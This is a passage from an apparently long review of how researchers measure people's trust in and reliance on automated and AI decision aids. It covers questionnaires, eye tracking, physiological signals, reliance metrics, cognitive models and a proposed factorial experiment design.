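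2 × 5 = 10 percentage points

and the other five come about in some other way. Five points per step on the trust scale is not much, and a researcher who compared people with the same aid might hardly notice it among all their other differences. It adds up to ten only because the better aid raised trust so much.

Noise in the ratings would make trust look less important than it is. If the trust measure has a consistency of 0.80 within each group, the five points will shrink to four. Only eight of the 15 points will then seem to pass through trust, and the other seven will seem to come from something else. A study that finds partial mediation may therefore underestimate it, and a small study may fail to detect it at all.

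The calculation could just as well overstate the effect of trust, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the better aid but not who trusts it. Among people with the same aid, those who are unsure of themselves may both rate it highly and follow it often. The calculation would then attribute an effect of self-doubt to trust. Patton therefore says that the mediation studies help explain how reliability and dependence are related, but do not allow strong conclusions about trust and dependence.

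*Personalized to Persuade* varied how warm the chatbot was and how closely it tailored its replies to the user. It found no evidence that either affected reliance through trust, even though trust in the chatbot's competence did predict reliance. A warm manner may do little to convince people that a chatbot is competent.

Reliance may also lead to trust. Patton traces this idea to a 1989 paper in which Sheridan suggested that people want to trust whatever they depend on. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* reports a consistent result. People with more learned dependency on AI put more trust in the health information it gave them, and the accuracy of the information affected their trust less. They may have come to depend on AI because they trusted it, or to trust it because they were used to depending on it. Either way, their trust and dependence would be closely correlated,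 but the correlation would not show that they could tell good advice from bad.

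## Whether trust can be observed as an experience

How closely trust correlates with reliance depends partly on what people mean when they rate their trust. A driver who rates her trust in her car at six out of seven may mean that she felt at ease on the motorway, or only that she thinks the car is reliable. Or she may remember that she kept her hands off the wheel and conclude that she must have trusted it. Of these, only the feeling of ease would be an experience of trust.

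*Measuring trust* (2023), which compares 46 trust questionnaires, argues that asking people about their trust is more direct than watching them, because trust is an attitude and people can behave in trusting ways without it. That is a good reason to ask, but people can report an attitude without feeling anything, as when a man truthfully says he trusts his dentist while thinking about something else.

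### What trust questionnaires cover

The 12-item checklist that the Army aviators filled in is the most widely used trust questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues proposed it in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements describe the system, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system is deceptive". Four describe the person's own attitude, such as "I am wary of the system". The last is "I am familiar with the system", which a person could say even of a system they strongly dislike.

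The instructions combine the same two things, since respondents rate the "intensity of your feeling of trust, or your impression of the system". A technician who has read the test results could follow these instructions correctly and give a high score for reliability without ever having depended on the system.

Jian and colleagues built the checklist from people's judgments about words. They asked 120 people how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people then compared 30 of the words in pairs, such as "love" and "sneaky", ten of them with automated systems in mind. The researchers grouped the words that these ten found similar and wrote a statement for each group. "The system is reliable" represents a group that includes honesty, friendship and love. None of these people had to use a machine for the study, so the checklist reflects what people associate with the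 word "trust" more than what it is like to trust a machine. Jian and colleagues said that it still needed testing in experiments.

Jian and colleagues found that the more closely people linked a word with trust, the less they linked it with distrust (a correlation of −0.95 for machines), and concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. Some of this pattern may come from people's knowledge of the language, since anyone who speaks English knows that wary people don't usually feel confident. *Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language* (2020) reports that known associations of trust and distrust can be extracted from written text alone.

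Later tests of the checklist are more encouraging. In the first study in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. They gave the better systems much higher trust scores. Together with factors such as age and general attitudes to machines, those scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in whether people intended to use the system. But the participants had only read about the systems, so the scores could not have recorded what it was like to depend on one.

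The checklist may also make people look more trusting than they are. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the checklist's scores are skewed towards positive ratings. An average of five out of seven is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. A difference between two groups is more informative, since the skew should affect both.

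Other questionnaires cover an even wider range. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the 19 statements of a scale by Moritz Körber, including "The developers are trustworthy", "I already know similar systems" and "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems". Someone could agree with all three without having a view of the system she is using.

In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis, Razin and Feigh (2023) found 62 questionnaires on trust in machines across 173 experiments. About a third of the experiments used a questionnaire their researchers had written. Many of the questionnaires came with little evidence of consistency or of validity (whether a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure). Only 17% of those that treat trust as a single thing came with any tests of both, compared with 54% of those that divide trust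 into several parts.

Even so, Razin and Feigh think that researchers are converging on a common picture of trust. They sorted the contents of 25 better-tested questionnaires into ten factors. The most common, found in 19 questionnaires, was trust in the system's capabilities. Fifteen included what they call affective trust, which, despite its name, they define as trusting that the system will support one's goals. They put warmth, comfort and liking under "emotional response", which they treat as something that leads to trust rather than as trust itself.

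They also limit their analysis to trust that people are conscious of and can therefore report. If Nguyen is right that people often don't notice their trust, 62 questionnaires could produce perfectly consistent results and still fail to measure that trust.

### Remembering and explaining

When a nurse rates the statement "I can trust the system" just after accepting its recommendation, her acceptance is one obvious piece of evidence for her answer. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour when they have no strong feeling to go on. If the nurse does this, her rating will match her behaviour whether or not she trusted the system when she accepted the recommendation.

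The best-known argument against relying on such reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their choice, so they offer a plausible theory, much as a bystander would.

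Trust is a plausible explanation for following advice, so a nurse who accepted a recommendation because she was running out of time might sincerely say that she trusted it. However, Nisbett and Wilson did not deny that people know what they are feeling or paying attention to, so their argument casts more doubt on "I accepted it because I trusted it" than on "I felt uneasy when I clicked".

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from unfair tests. Nisbett and Wilson often compared groups that had seen different versions of an experiment, but a participant who has seen only one version cannot know how the other would have affected her. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on thoughts they were attending to, especially if they report them at once and nobody asks them to explain them.

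The maze experiments also suggest that people do not always infer trust from their behaviour, since many who went back to a robot after it failed did not report trusting it. Participants could answer that trust had played no part in their decision, an option most questionnaires do not offer.

People may also forget how much they trusted a machine before they are asked about it. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, analysed 25 people who sat in a simulated self-driving car during eight near-collisions. On a five-point scale of how high the drivers kept their hands on the wheel, one group averaged 3.60 and the other 2.45. Petkac and colleagues interpret higher hands as lower trust, but the two groups' trust ratings after the drives did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the drivers' memory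 of how much they had trusted the car may have faded before they filled in the questionnaires.

A simpler explanation is that the drivers followed their instructions. The researchers had told the group with the higher hands that they were "expected to have [their] hands on the steering wheel", and had told the other group only to be ready to take over. The car behaved the same way for both groups. Following these instructions would produce this result even if everyone trusted the car equally and remembered it perfectly.

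Researchers can avoid relying on drivers' memory by asking about trust during the drive. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on Dutch roads, with and without automated steering and speed control. An experimenter in the back seat asked them to rate their trust aloud every 40 seconds. Their spoken ratings of trust in the automation averaged about 75%, compared with about 65% on the questionnaires. Some drivers may have given higher ratings aloud because the experimenter was listening, but the wording and scales also differed.

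Drivers also rated their trust in the whole situation about eight points higher than their trust in the automation. Stapel and colleagues think the gap reflects the drivers' confidence in themselves. A driver may feel safe because she knows she can take over, so even a sincere report of feeling safe may not show that she trusts the car.

The drivers were also supposed to squeeze a sensor with their thumb whenever they felt at risk. Half of them occasionally forgot, half occasionally squeezed too late, and six found the task distracting. Only eight had no difficulty with it. Asking people to report a feeling as it happens relies less on their memory, but it adds a task to what they are already doing.

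### Interviews and thinking aloud

In an interview, people can give reasons that the researcher did not think to include in a rating scale. It would have been hard to learn from a trust rating that the computer science student avoided teaching assistants because she didn't want to bother them. But an interviewer can also suggest ideas to people, which may be why students in the dormitory experiment mentioned a bomb.

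A patient interviewer can help people remember how they made a choice. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) had people choose between two photographs of faces and secretly swapped the photographs before asking about the choice. In earlier, similar experiments, most people missed the swap and explained a choice they had not made. In the 2013 study, when an interviewer first guided participants back through the moment of choosing, they noticed the swap in 80% of cases. A similar interview might help a nurse recall whether she had considered that the recommendation could be wrong, but only if she had thought or felt something she could recall.

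Thinking aloud removes most of the delay, because people say what is on their minds while they work. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons, covering nearly 3,500 people, to see whether thinking aloud changes what people do. People who only voiced their thoughts took longer but did not perform measurably better or worse. Performance improved when people were asked to describe or explain what they were doing.

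In research on automation, a clinician who has to explain why she is accepting each recommendation may check it more carefully than usual and accept fewer wrong ones. The researcher would then overestimate how carefully she checks recommendations on the ward. Voicing her thoughts without explaining them is less likely to change how she checks, but it takes time, and with 45 seconds for each case she may not have enough.

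She may also never mention the system's reliability. Nguyen would expect this from someone who trusts the system, but we would equally expect it from someone who has never thought about whether it is reliable.

### Where people look

Eye trackers record where people look without interrupting them. If a pilot trusts an automated system to monitor some gauges, she has less reason to look at them herself. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who put more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less. It found no such relationship for trust in how the automation works or in its designers' purpose. Petkac and colleagues cite a similar link in automated driving.

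This makes sense if people look in order to check. Someone who doubts that the alarm will catch a fault should watch the gauges, while someone who merely doesn't understand the alarm may have no reason to. The result supports a link between looking and expectations of performance, but it does not show that people who look less feel anything.

People also look away for reasons other than trust. When steering became harder in the earlier flight simulation by Sato and others, people spent less time looking at the gauges and reported less trust in the alarm. A researcher who treated looking less as a sign of trust would have concluded that trust had risen.

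The difficulty is greater when researchers have several eye measures to choose from. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, had 13 people watch a simulated car drive itself along the same route three times, first normally, then aggressively and hesitantly in random order. The aggressive car hit kerbs and took corners too wide, while the hesitant one braked early and stopped for too long.

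| | Normal | Aggressive | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, compared with normal | | Lower | No significant change |
| Eye movements that were large jumps | 9.7% | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Number of long fixations (over 0.4 seconds) | 115 | 134 | 201 |
| Average length of a fixation | 0.60 seconds | 0.66 seconds | 0.55 seconds |

Li and colleagues suggest that people made fewer large eye jumps during the aggressive drive because they were watching the road more intently. They also suggest that the many long fixations (pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot) during the hesitant drive may reflect reduced trust. But reported trust did not clearly fall during that drive, and the average fixation was shorter than in the normal drive. A car that creeps and keeps stopping also probably takes longer to complete the route, which gives people time for more fixations of every length.

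### Sweat, heartbeat and brain activity

Researchers can also measure bodily reactions without asking people questions. When people are alert or alarmed, they sweat slightly more, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. Their hearts may also beat faster and their pupils widen. Stapel and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers had lower skin conductance and reported more trust when an automated car drove safely than when it took risks.

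Their own study shows how hard such signals are to interpret outside a laboratory. They recorded skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size to see whether they could detect when drivers felt at risk, but feeling at risk is not quite the same as lacking trust. A lorry may alarm a driver who still trusts her car to brake for it.

Skin conductance gave the clearest response, but it stood out from ordinary driving in fewer than half of the risky events. During hard braking, it peaked more than a second before the car was slowing fastest, so Stapel and colleagues think it reflected the sense of danger rather than the effort of braking. Heart rate rose only during hard braking, and pupils widened only during hard braking and when the car steered to stay in its lane.

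The researchers also trained a computer program to recognise risky events from ten seconds of all three signals. It correctly classified about 59% of risky events and 64% of uneventful periods. At these rates, if a driver felt at risk in five out of every 100 such periods, the program would detect about three of the five but also raise about 34 false alarms. Stapel and colleagues conclude that the signals respond to perceived risk but are not specific enough to identify individual events.

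Averages over longer periods are no easier to interpret. Judging by skin conductance, drivers were slightly more aroused with the automation on, and they rated their trust in the situation two points lower. Lower trust could explain both, but drivers' steering also conflicted with the automation's about three times a minute, and the effort of correcting the wheel may by itself have raised their arousal.

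Even the direction of an effect can vary. Stapel and colleagues cite one study in which stress raised heart rate and another that found the opposite. In their own study, heart rate fell as the drive went on, probably because people settled down.

Brain recordings have similar problems. Li and colleagues used 24 electrodes on participants' heads to record the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). They measured the strength of this activity in four frequency bands during the four seconds before events such as hitting a kerb. At the front of the head, activity in all four bands was weaker in both the aggressive and the hesitant drive than in the normal one.

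If weaker activity at the front of the head were a sign of distrust, people should have distrusted the hesitant car too, but their ratings show no clear sign that they did. They may have lost trust without reporting it, or the EEG may have picked up something else. Li and colleagues note that researchers associate the front of the brain with mental workload, and it may take more effort to watch a car that behaves oddly. The normal drive also always came first, so people may have been more tired or more used to the simulator in the other two. Li and colleagues call their results preliminary, which seems right for a study of 13 people.

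### When several measures agree

Agreement between different measures is better evidence than any one of them, because they tend to go wrong in different ways. A habit of choosing high numbers inflates a driver's ratings without changing how much she sweats, and a warm day makes her sweat more but probably doesn't change where she looks. If she reports more trust in the car after a month, checks the road less and sweats less when it brakes, three unrelated errors are unlikely to explain all three changes.

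But the measures can also agree because they share a cause other than trust. On an empty road in good weather, a driver may give high ratings, look around less and sweat little because there is nothing to worry about. The drivers in the Netherlands trusted the situation more on quiet highways than on busy ones, while their trust in the automation did not clearly depend on the road. Someone who measured only their calmness could easily have concluded that they trusted the car more on quiet highways.

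Researchers often judge other measures of trust by how well they match questionnaires. Li and colleagues collected trust ratings as the "ground truth" for their recordings, and Stapel and colleagues note that other researchers treat ratings the same way. If a team keeps only the brain signals that match a questionnaire, those signals will tend to share its faults. They might let the team estimate a driver's rating without interrupting her, but not find out whether the rating described a feeling, an opinion of the car or a memory of what she did.

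Agreement between what a person says, does and feels could still be good evidence of trust in Lee and See's sense. If a driver says she expects the car to brake, does not check whether it will, and is not alarmed when it brakes late, she probably does expect it to help her. Lee and See think people feel trust as well as think it, but their definition does not require a feeling unique to trust.

To isolate such a feeling, researchers would need a sign that appears when people trust a machine but not when they are merely calm, confident in themselves or unaware of any risk. None of these measures provides one. For example, two passengers in a self-driving car might both be reading, with slow heartbeats and their eyes off the road, even though one trusts the car completely and the other thinks a person is steering it from a remote office. A researcher could tell them apart by asking what they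 think is driving, but their answers would reveal their beliefs, and both might say they feel nothing in particular.

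## How experiments separate the explanations

People who follow a system for different reasons should react differently when their situation changes. For example, a nurse who accepts a system's diagnosis because she has no time to check it may well check it if she gets ten more minutes, while one who accepts it because she thinks the system is excellent may spend the time on something else. Researchers can use such differences to test the explanations, even though no questionnaire or sensor isolates trust.

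The table pairs each explanation for why people follow automation with one change. Someone who follows it for that reason should follow it less after the change.

| Why she follows | What researchers change | What else the change may do |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | She sees the system make errors | Teaches her that it can fail, if she didn't know |
| Uncertainty | She gets training in the task | Helps her spot the system's errors, which may lower her trust |
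| Ignorance | She learns the system's error rate | Lowers her trust, or raises it if she expected worse |
| Mental overload | She gets more time | Lets her work out an answer, so she is less unsure |
| Social pressure | She answers in private | Gives her less reason to be careful, since nobody will see her mistakes |

The last column shows why one change rarely identifies the right explanation. Ignorance and trust are especially hard to separate, because people who learn that a system often fails will usually trust it less. Telling them where it fails helps separate the two. Suppose a translation program is good with ordinary text but often gets numbers wrong. If users who learn this start checking only the numbers, they probably just hadn't known about the weakness. If they start checking every sentence, the warning has lowered their trust in the whole program.

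A change that has no effect can also mislead researchers, because a person may have two reasons to follow a machine's advice, each sufficient on its own. For example, a nurse may have no time to check an automated diagnosis and not know how to check it either. She would need both time and training to do so. A researcher who gave one group of such nurses more time and another group training would find that neither change worked, and might wrongly rule out both explanations.

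### Recording an answer before the advice

To calculate the switch rate, researchers need people's answers from before and after the advice. Psychologists used this design to study advice between people before anyone applied it to AI. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

The switch rate shows how often people gave way in disagreements, but not whether they did so at the right times. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore divide the disagreements into two kinds and propose a measure for each:

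relative AI reliance = correct advice accepted ÷ all correct advice received, when the first answer was wrong

relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected ÷ all wrong advice received, when the first answer was right

Suppose two people, A and B, answer a long series of two-choice questions, and each person's first answer differs from an aid's answer 100 times. With only two choices, one of the two answers must be right each time. For each person, the aid is right in 70 of these cases and the first answer is right in the other 30.

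| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 68 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Switch rate | 80% | 80% |
| Relative AI reliance | 97% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 20% |
| Right in the end | 68 + 18 = 86 | 56 + 6 = 62 |

A and B follow the aid equally often, but A ends up with 24 more right answers. B accepts 80% of both the correct and the wrong recommendations, as we would expect from someone who switched at random four times out of five. She would have done better by accepting every recommendation, since the aid alone was right 70 times.

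Each measure is hard to interpret without the other, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues illustrates. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. About half of the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the words the verdict was based on. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on about half of them.

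Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, and Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. However, the same figures measure how often people switched to each kind of advice.

| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| With explanations | 38.9% | 30.6% |

People who received no explanations rejected most of the wrong advice because they rejected most advice in general. They were barely more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice, and their accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5% to 53.9%. Explanations seem to have helped a little, because people who received them accepted more correct advice but not clearly more wrong advice.

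People who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its correct advice and rejected less of its wrong advice. Both relationships were weak, and participants rated their trust at the end. Still, we would expect this pattern if trust makes people switch to the AI's advice more often in general, and there is no sign here that trust helps them choose when to switch.

When advice is usually correct, people can raise their score for appropriate reliance just by following more of it, even if they get no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they increased how often people followed correct and incorrect advice by similar amounts, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

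### Cases that the measures leave out

Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which a person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the aid or on their own judgment. Other researchers count these cases. Suppose a doctor wrongly thinks that a patient has a cold, a program agrees, and she sticks to her diagnosis. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used the traditional scoring, under which she has overrelied on the program. Ten others used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, which exclude her case.

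Blaming the program for a mistake the doctor had already made seems unfair, but excluding her case could hide an effect of the program, because she might have ordered another test if its answer hadn't matched hers. In the drone experiments, people became much surer of their answers when the robot's answers matched. A researcher who looks only at disagreements can't see whether agreement stops people from checking.

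*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also uses people's first answers to work out how well they could have done. It compares their results with those of the person alone, the AI alone, and an ideal user who makes the best possible use of both answers. The ideal user is a fairer standard than perfection, because even an ideal user can't reject wrong advice that looks just like correct advice.

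Asking people for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people may cling to an answer they have already given, which could explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice. But Spillner and colleagues found that people who answered first accepted more wrong advice.

Requiring people to answer before they see the system's advice creates a more basic problem for research on mental overload. A busy nurse who must make her own diagnosis first can no longer save work by accepting the system's. Or she may enter a hasty guess to get to the advice, then switch because she doesn't trust her guess. The researcher would record that she was unsure, but not that a lack of time made her unsure.

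### What a good score leaves open

A's score of 86 suggests that she used the aid well, but we can't tell from the score how she did it. Suppose her task was to identify objects in photographs. She could have accepted 68 correct recommendations and 12 wrong ones in at least two ways.

In the first explanation, she knows nothing about the aid and switches to its answer whenever she is unsure of her own. She is sure of her first answer in 20 of the 100 disagreements, and that answer is right in 18 of them. She is unsure in the other 80, where her first answer is right only 12 times. Keeping her answer in the 20 and switching in the 80 gives exactly the results in the table.

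In the second, she has learned that the aid often fails on blurred photographs. It is wrong in 18 of the 20 disagreements about blurred photographs. She rejects its advice on all 20 and accepts it on the other 80, where it is right 68 times. Her results are the same as before.

Only the second A knows the system's limits, and she is an example of informed reliance if she accepts the remaining risk. The first A would switch just as readily to a worse aid's answer whenever she felt unsure. A researcher could tell them apart by asking A how confident she was in each first answer, or by secretly replacing the aid with one that fails on dark photographs instead of blurred ones. After the replacement, the second A would make many more mistakes until she noticed the change.

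Even that test would not show whether A trusts the aid. In the first case, she may think highly of it, or think only that it must be better than her guesses. In the second, she may feel comfortable with the aid on clear photographs, or she may expect trouble every time, like the courier with the satnav. B's score is equally ambiguous, because she may trust the aid blindly or be too tired to care which answers she changes.

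### Inferring a strategy from choices

Some researchers try to learn more from people's choices by using mathematical models. They write down several ways a person might combine her own judgment with advice, work out what choices each would lead her to make, and see which best fits her real choices.

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate what proportion of a pattern was blue or orange. After each estimate, participants usually saw a recommendation on a second scale and could revise their answer. They then learned the true proportion. In the averaging model, a person always moves the same fraction of the way towards the recommendation, and this fraction is called the weight of advice.

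This model has two alternatives. A recommendation far from someone's own estimate might make her doubt herself and move more than her usual fraction of the way toward it, or it might make her doubt the machine and move less. Averaging across many people could hide both reactions, so Love and colleagues gave each person more than 100 patterns and fitted the models to each person separately.

They did this for an early and a late phase of the experiment, both with accurate recommendations. Averaging was the best model for 77 people in at least one phase, but for only 36 in both. Four people consistently doubted themselves, and nobody consistently doubted the machine. Averaging therefore seems common but less universal than the paper's title suggests. However, Love and colleagues point out that people may have needed time to settle into a strategy after the recommendations changed.

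Between the two phases, the recommendations became much worse. The errors in the table are in percentage points.

| | Early phase | Middle phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of first answers | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| Average error of recommendations | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.75 |
| Weight of advice | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average error of final answers | 1.58 | 2.75 | 1.79 |

People gave less weight to bad recommendations, and only partly restored that weight when the recommendations improved again. In both phases with accurate recommendations, people would have done better to copy them.

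Lower trust could explain the incomplete recovery, but so could practice, since people's first answers had improved by the late phase and they needed less help. Love and colleagues reply that people's final answers got worse between the early and late phases, so people must have reduced the weight they gave the machine by more than their improvement justified. That rules out a sensible response to better skills, but people may have become overconfident in their own answers. The weight depends on how good a person thinks the machine is compared with herself, and Love and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only "relative trust".

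An average weight can also be misleading. Someone with an average weight of 0.3 might always move 30% of the way toward the advice, or might copy it three times in ten and ignore it otherwise, never combining it with their own estimate.

### Estimating answers that people never gave

Other models help when people see the advice immediately and give no first answer. Schemmer and colleagues mention one by Tejeda and colleagues that estimates reliance, which is not directly observed, from other data. Tejeda and colleagues had people classify distorted pictures, sometimes with an AI's help and sometimes without. Their model uses the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each picture's difficulty. It then uses these estimates to calculate how likely a person would have been to classify a picture correctly alone when they saw it only with help.

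If θ is this chance and α is the chance that she switches when she disagrees with the AI, then when the AI is right

chance that her final answer is right = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Suppose that, on pictures the AI gets right, a participant would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 84% of the time with the AI's help. The AI has raised her success rate by 24 of a possible 40 percentage points, so α is 0.6. A researcher who looked only at agreement would say that she followed the AI 84% of the time, but in many of those cases she would have been right without it.

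The method assumes that people think about a picture in the same way whether or not advice is on the screen. But a busy person may stop looking at the pictures once she has the AI's answers. She then has no hidden first answer to switch from, and α describes the effect of the advice but not what she did. To check the method, Tejeda and colleagues ran a second version in which people answered before seeing the advice. The switching they observed followed the same pattern as their estimates, with people switching more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate.

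The researchers describe α as a tendency to trust the AI's advice. But α is estimated only from choices and confidence, so a person who switches to the AI's advice to save effort will also have a high α. The same caution applies to *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. It criticises earlier models for treating reliance as a calculation of costs and benefits, and argues that emotions such as trust often drive reliance. Modellers need evidence from outside the model to show that a hidden quantity they call trust does measure trust.

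A single formula may also fit some people and not others. *Mix and Match* treats users as a mixture of types, each with its own way of making decisions, and infers the types from the users' choices. If half of a group followed an aid out of self-doubt and half to save effort, a model of the average user might not describe either half.

### What response times add

Evidence-accumulation models use the time people take as well as the answers they give. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) explains them using three quantities: the rate at which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer, the threshold of evidence at which she responds, and her starting point. A more cautious person sets a higher threshold, and a person may start closer to one answer because she prefers it from the outset.

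In one experiment, 46 people recruited online looked at X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one half of the experiment and from other participants in the other half. People agreed with both sources about equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. In the best model, the delay came from a higher threshold for the AI's advice. The result was similar in a second experiment, in which the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists.

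van Maanen and colleagues conclude that people were more cautious with the AI but did not think it less reliable. A researcher who counted only agreements would have found no difference at all. The conclusion depends on the models they compared, though. None of these allowed the time people need for everything except the decision, such as reading the label, to differ between the two sources. If the word "AI" simply made people pause before they began to decide, the model might have mistaken the pause for caution.

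Response times can also show how advice affects a decision. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes a model of how air traffic controllers decide whether two aircraft will come too close to each other. Advice can count directly as evidence for the recommended answer (excitation), or it can slow the build-up of evidence for the other answer (inhibition). Researchers measure the two effects by comparing decisions made with advice to similar decisions made without it.

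A simplified example, without the real model's random variation, shows the difference. Suppose a controller responds once the evidence for either answer reaches 2 units. Without advice, she gathers 2 units a second for "conflict" and 1 for "no conflict", so she says "conflict" after one second. Now suppose the aid wrongly recommends "no conflict".

| | Evidence per second for "conflict" | Evidence per second for "no conflict" | Response |
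|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.0 | 1.0 | "Conflict" after 1.0 second |
| Excitation | 2.0 | 2.5 | "No conflict" after 0.8 seconds |
| Inhibition | 0.8 | 1.0 | "No conflict" after 2.0 seconds |

She follows the same bad advice in the last two rows. With excitation she decides faster than she would have alone, and with inhibition she hesitates.

*Automated decision aids* (2023) reports an experiment with this task in which the aid was right either 75% or 95% of the time. People counted the more reliable aid's advice directly as evidence, but mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, without counting its advice directly. People who relied more on counting advice directly also reported more trust, and the paper suggests that trust may affect decisions through this direct use of advice.

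This is some of the more specific evidence for a link between trust and following, because it connects people's trust ratings to a particular change in how they decide, but it is still a correlation. Someone who wants to save effort might also let the aid's answer count directly in her decision, and come to trust the aid because she depends on it.

### An experiment that varies several causes at once

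Since one person can have several reasons to follow automation, an experiment should vary several factors in combination, which is called a factorial design. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study with features that would be useful in such a design. Participants will sort shapes on a conveyor belt and decide how much of the work to hand over to a robot called Otto. The belt will stop after every 20 pieces so that they can rate their trust in Otto and in their own ability. The researchers will adjust the belt's speed so that each person could sort about 80% of the pieces alone, which makes the work about equally demanding for everyone.

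Otto can be slow, but he never sorts a shape wrongly, so the game can't show whether people accept wrong answers. An experiment to test this report's explanations would need an aid that makes mistakes, some of which should follow a pattern people could learn.

Suppose participants decide from photographs whether machine parts are cracked. Half of the photographs are dark. Without an aid, people correctly judge 85% of the bright photographs and 65% of the dark ones. Each participant works with one of two aids.

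| | Bright photographs | Dark photographs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Better aid | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Worse aid | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Half of the people with each aid also do a second task, such as keeping a moving dot inside a circle, with the difficulty adjusted to their ability. Half of the people with the second task and half of those without it learn beforehand how often their aid is right about bright and dark photographs, which makes eight groups in total.

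Each person should keep the same aid throughout, because reliability had less effect on people's performance when Zhang and colleagues mixed different levels of it at random in their second experiment. Every group should also see some of the same photographs with the same advice. Otherwise people might follow the better aid more only because it contradicted their weakest guesses, as may have happened in Holland and colleagues' experiment.

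Before each photograph, the participant learns whether it will be bright or dark. She rates how likely she is to be right alone, how likely the aid is to be right, and how much she trusts the aid to help her. Because she gives the ratings before she chooses, she can't adjust them to fit her choice. In half of the blocks, she answers before seeing the advice. In the other half, the advice appears with the photograph, and the researchers could estimate switching with a model like Tejeda and colleagues' and some photographs shown without advice. Nobody else sees her answers, which keeps social pressure low in every group.

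The main outcomes would have these meanings:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| People trust the better aid more and follow it more, and people with equal trust follow equally | Reliability affects following mainly through trust |
| People follow the better aid more but don't report more trust | Habit, or trust that people don't notice |
| The second task increases following but changes no ratings | Mental overload |
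| The second task increases following and lowers self-confidence | Uncertainty explains at least part of the effect |
| Disclosure reduces following only for the worse aid on dark photographs | People had not known where the aid fails |
| Disclosure reduces trust and following for both aids on all photographs | The warning lowered trust in general |

The two results for disclosure differ because the better aid is still more accurate than most people on dark photographs. Someone who understands the figures should keep following the better aid on those photographs, unless she is unusually sure of her own answer, and should be much less willing to follow the worse one. If she stops following both aids, she has become more suspicious without using what she learned.

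If disclosure changes nothing, participants may have already guessed the error rates, forgotten them or not believed them. The researchers should ask at the end how often the aid was wrong and on which photographs. Participants who answer correctly and follow the better aid on dark photographs are making an informed choice, while those who answer correctly but follow the worse aid there have another reason, perhaps the demands of the second task. If disclosure helps only participants without a second task, those with one may know the aid's limits but be too busy to act on them.

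The two kinds of block help to identify overload. If the second task makes people follow the advice more often only when it appears with the photograph, they are probably using the advice to avoid inspecting the part. If the task also makes people switch more often after giving a first answer, the extra work has probably made their first answers worse or made people less willing to stick to them.

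Frequent questions about trust might make people suspicious, as Nguyen's account would suggest. To test this, another group should do the same work without rating their trust. If they follow the aid more than the participants who gave ratings, the questions have changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain.

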